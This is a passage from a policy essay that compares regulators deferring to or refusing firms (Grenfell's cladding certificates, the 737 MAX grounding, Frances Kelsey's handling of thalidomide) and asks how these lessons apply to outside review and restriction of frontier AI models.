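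Builders rarely test such products themselves and instead look for a certificate. The most trusted certificates came from the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a private body that manufacturers pay to assess their products. The BBA issued one for Reynobond 55 PE in January 2008, and Arconic used it to support British sales until after the fire, according to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry. In April 2014 Arconic sent a copy to Harley, the firm that installed Grenfell's cladding.

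Inside Housing's *Systematic dishonesty by product manufacturers very significant reason for Grenfell's deadly cladding* quotes the inquiry's finding that manufacturers' dishonest strategies had succeeded "in a large measure due to the incompetence of the BBA". The inquiry also criticised the BBA's ingrained willingness to accommodate its customers. This makes Grenfell the hardest of the four cases to assign to one cause. Arconic hid evidence, and the BBA, which needed the manufacturers' business, did not examine the evidence it had rigorously enough. A more skilled certifier might have asked for the missing tests, but it would still have had a commercial reason not to insist on them.

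Other bodies then relied on the BBA. Local Authority Building Control (LABC), which represents council building inspectors, issued its own certificates, but the inquiry heard that in practice it relied completely on the BBA's. One official agreed to assess a product for LABC partly because he knew a colleague would check his work. The colleague testified that he would probably not have looked beyond the BBA certificate. Heath's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 28*, for Inside Housing, reports that contractors and building inspectors also said BBA certificates had led them to trust the products. The national accreditation service, which supervised the certifiers, failed to monitor them adequately, according to a summary by the law firm Beale & Co.

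So a building could pass several checks that all depended on one assessment. The same could happen in AI if a state agency accepts a verifier's certificate, the verifier accepts the developer's test results, and an insurer relies on both. According to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report*, certificates of this kind had become "a powerful marketing tool" by the time of the tower's refurbishment. A certificate would have similar marketing value for an AI developer.

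### The countries that grounded the MAX first

China grounded the 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, a day after the Ethiopian crash, and the European Union followed on 12 March. That day the FAA said its review had found no systemic problem and no basis for a grounding. It grounded the aircraft on 13 March, after Canada had also done so, once it had identified similarities between the Ethiopian crash and an earlier one.

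The FAA knew the most about the aircraft. Its analysts estimated in December 2018 that without a fix the MAX might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency judged that warning pilots would keep the risk acceptable while Boeing corrected the software. China and the EU had mostly relied on the FAA's certification when they admitted the MAX in 2017, so they knew less about how MCAS worked and what Boeing planned to do about it.

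A regulator could find the two MAX crashes alarming without having read any of Boeing's code. Modern airliners have roughly one fatal crash in 5 million flights, and the MAX had made about half a million flights. If it were as safe as other airliners, it would have had an expected 0.1 fatal crashes by then, and the chance of two or more would have been about one in 200. With dozens of aircraft types in service, the chance of such a coincidence in at least one of them is higher, but both of these aircraft were new and both had crashed within minutes of take-off.

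The FAA's greater knowledge may even have delayed the agency, because it provided an explanation for the first crash and a remedy to defend. Grounding the aircraft would also have meant admitting that the FAA's certification and its response to the first crash had failed, while the other regulators had fewer decisions of their own to reverse.

The European and Chinese regulators were not disinterested either. The EU is home to Airbus, Boeing's main rival, and China was in a trade dispute with the United States and developing its own airliner. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023, more than two years after the FAA had cleared it, and safety concerns probably do not explain the whole delay. Whatever their motives, the regulators were right to ground the plane in March 2019 on the evidence available. A reviewer biased against a firm can still be the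 first to notice that its product is dangerous.

### Frances Kelsey's requests for data

Only one of these refusals came before a product went on sale. In September 1960 the drug company William S. Merrell applied to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany and Britain. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the FDA the month before.

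Under the law at the time, a company could start selling a new drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. The default therefore favoured the company, as it would under Gottheimer's AI bill. Kelsey got round this because the 60 days did not start until the application was complete. She and her colleagues, a chemist and another pharmacologist, found a good deal missing. For example, the company could not properly explain how the body absorbed the drug, and many of its reports from doctors read more like testimonials than studies.

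Frances Kelsey reviewed Merrell's application to sell thalidomide in the United States for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In early 1961 she saw a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor who suspected that the drug had damaged his patients' nerves, and she asked Merrell about it. She later asked for evidence that thalidomide was safe in pregnancy, because she knew from earlier research on quinine that a fetus may not handle a drug as an adult does. Merrell's staff contacted the FDA about 50 times and complained to her superiors, who supported her.

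In November 1961 doctors in Germany linked thalidomide to babies born with missing or shortened limbs. Merrell withdrew its FDA application in March 1962. The drug harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide. The FDA counted 17 in the United States, where Merrell had distributed samples to doctors as part of what it called a trial.

When Kelsey withheld approval of thalidomide, nobody had yet shown that it caused birth defects. The law let her do so because the company had not answered reasonable questions. The burden of proof worked much as Aghion and Tirole describe. Kelsey needed to know enough pharmacology to notice which answers were missing, but that took much less expertise than discovering the harm herself would have.

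### Why these refusals held

Every institution that deferred had people who objected. FAA specialists objected to the rudder cable, a Boeing representative objected to MCAS, and Segarra objected to Goldman's policy. In each case somebody senior sided with the firm or let the matter drop, whereas Kelsey's superiors did neither. Whether an objection led to a refusal or was forgotten often depended on one level of management, and hiring more stubborn reviewers, as Beim advised, doesn't change who they report to.

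The reviewers who successfully refused also depended little on the firms they reviewed. Kelsey needed only answers from Merrell, and withholding them would only delay the approval the company needed from her. China's regulator could ground Boeing's aircraft without any data from Boeing. By contrast, the New York Fed's examiners feared that Goldman would disclose less, and the BBA needed manufacturers to keep buying its certificates.

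The refusals were also provisional. Kelsey could withhold approval of thalidomide without declaring it dangerous, and a regulator can lift a grounding within a day. A reviewer who can say "not yet" needs far less evidence than one who must either approve a product or condemn it permanently. The Commission's power under the AI Act to restrict a model while it requests documents, and the FRONTIER Act's proposed power to suspend one, would give AI officials a similar option.

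In both cases, the decisive evidence came from harm that had already happened. China and the EU acted after 346 deaths. Kelsey's questions delayed thalidomide for 14 months, until doctors in countries that had already approved it discovered the harm it caused. If every country's regulator had been as careful, thalidomide might have harmed far fewer people, but its danger might also have taken longer to discover.

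### The cases that no one investigated

Governments order inquiries into disasters, not into cases where a regulator trusted a power company and nothing went wrong, so a collection of inquiries will always make deference look worse than it is.

According to figures cited by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, four American aircraft manufacturers together approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018. The FAA had used delegation in some form for more than 50 years. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines made more than 10 million flights a year and had one passenger death. This record shows that a regulator's heavy reliance on a firm's engineers doesn't always lead to disasters. It doesn't show that delegation made flying safe, since pilots, maintenance crews and older designs all contributed. The committee's staff argue that the good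 record bred complacency, which would mean that sound deference gradually became unsound.

Wrong refusals are also missing from the record. Kelsey received a medal from President Kennedy for holding back thalidomide, but an examiner who held back a harmless and useful drug for the same 14 months would not have faced an inquiry. Patients who might have benefited seldom know that the drug existed. Congress tightened the drug laws in 1962, largely because of thalidomide, and Peltzman later estimated that the number of new drugs reaching the market fell by more than half. Other economists dispute how much of the fall the law caused.

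Hindsight also limits what can be learned from the inquiries. Investigators who know that MCAS caused the crashes can search 600,000 pages for the emails about MCAS. In 2016, when a Boeing engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue, a colleague replied that he didn't think so. That exchange was one of a great many about a new aircraft, most of which concerned faults that never hurt anyone. The inquiries therefore help explain how reviewers give way, but they are poor evidence of how often it happens.

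### How far the comparison with AI holds

An FAA engineer who had seen the simulator result could have compared the pilot's ten-second response with the four seconds assumed. Reviewers of frontier models have no such number for most of the risks that worry them. The nearest substitutes are thresholds that developers have written themselves. An outsider who knows less than the firm can still hold it to a standard it has already published. METR could challenge Anthropic in November 2026 because Anthropic had set a threshold in advance, but OpenAI did not disclose its criteria for gpt-oss.

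Accident records are harder to replace. A crashed airliner leaves wreckage and a list of passengers, and airlines count their flights. OpenAI needed at least a week to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own models. The incident-reporting laws in California and New York should eventually produce a count of incidents, but reviewers will learn little from that count without a measure of how much the models are used. Each new model also differs from the one whose incidents are on record, whereas the second MAX crash was informative because it involved the same design as the first.

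Delays also have different effects in AI because models are replaced quickly. Thalidomide remained the same drug during the 14 months that Kelsey waited. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and 13 months later the government was blocking Fable 5. A reviewer who held back a model for 14 months would be withholding something obsolete. This makes Kelsey's method more expensive for the developer, which loses most of the model's useful life. The delay may harm the public less than a delayed medicine would, because users can usually turn to a slightly older model. The developer could also drop the stalled application and submit a newer model, and the reviewer would have to start again.

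To keep up, reviewers may be tempted to examine only what has changed since the last model. The FAA did this with the 737 MAX, which it treated as the latest version of an aircraft it had first certified in 1967. Its international panel warned that a review confined to the changes could miss how a small change affected the whole aircraft, including the crew. That risk is probably greater for AI models, because further training can change a model's behaviour in areas nobody meant to touch, whereas engineers can identify which part of an aircraft they altered.

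Kelsey benefited from evidence of harm in countries that had approved thalidomide before hers. Developers often release a model in many countries at once, so one government can seldom learn from another's experience. The earliest users are usually the developer's own staff, and the earliest warnings are in its internal logs. An outside reviewer who wants early evidence of harm therefore has to get it from the firm under review, which is an argument for embedded assessors even though they depend on their host.

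Withdrawal is also not always possible. Airlines can park an aircraft, and a developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. For those models, refusal works only before release, and these inquiries include only one example of a refusal at that stage.

The June order against Anthropic resembles the groundings in some ways. Officials acted quickly, on limited knowledge, and reversed the decision within weeks. But China's reason for grounding the MAX was public, and other regulators could weigh the same two crashes and judge for themselves. The American government published no finding about Fable 5, so regulators in other countries had nothing to check.
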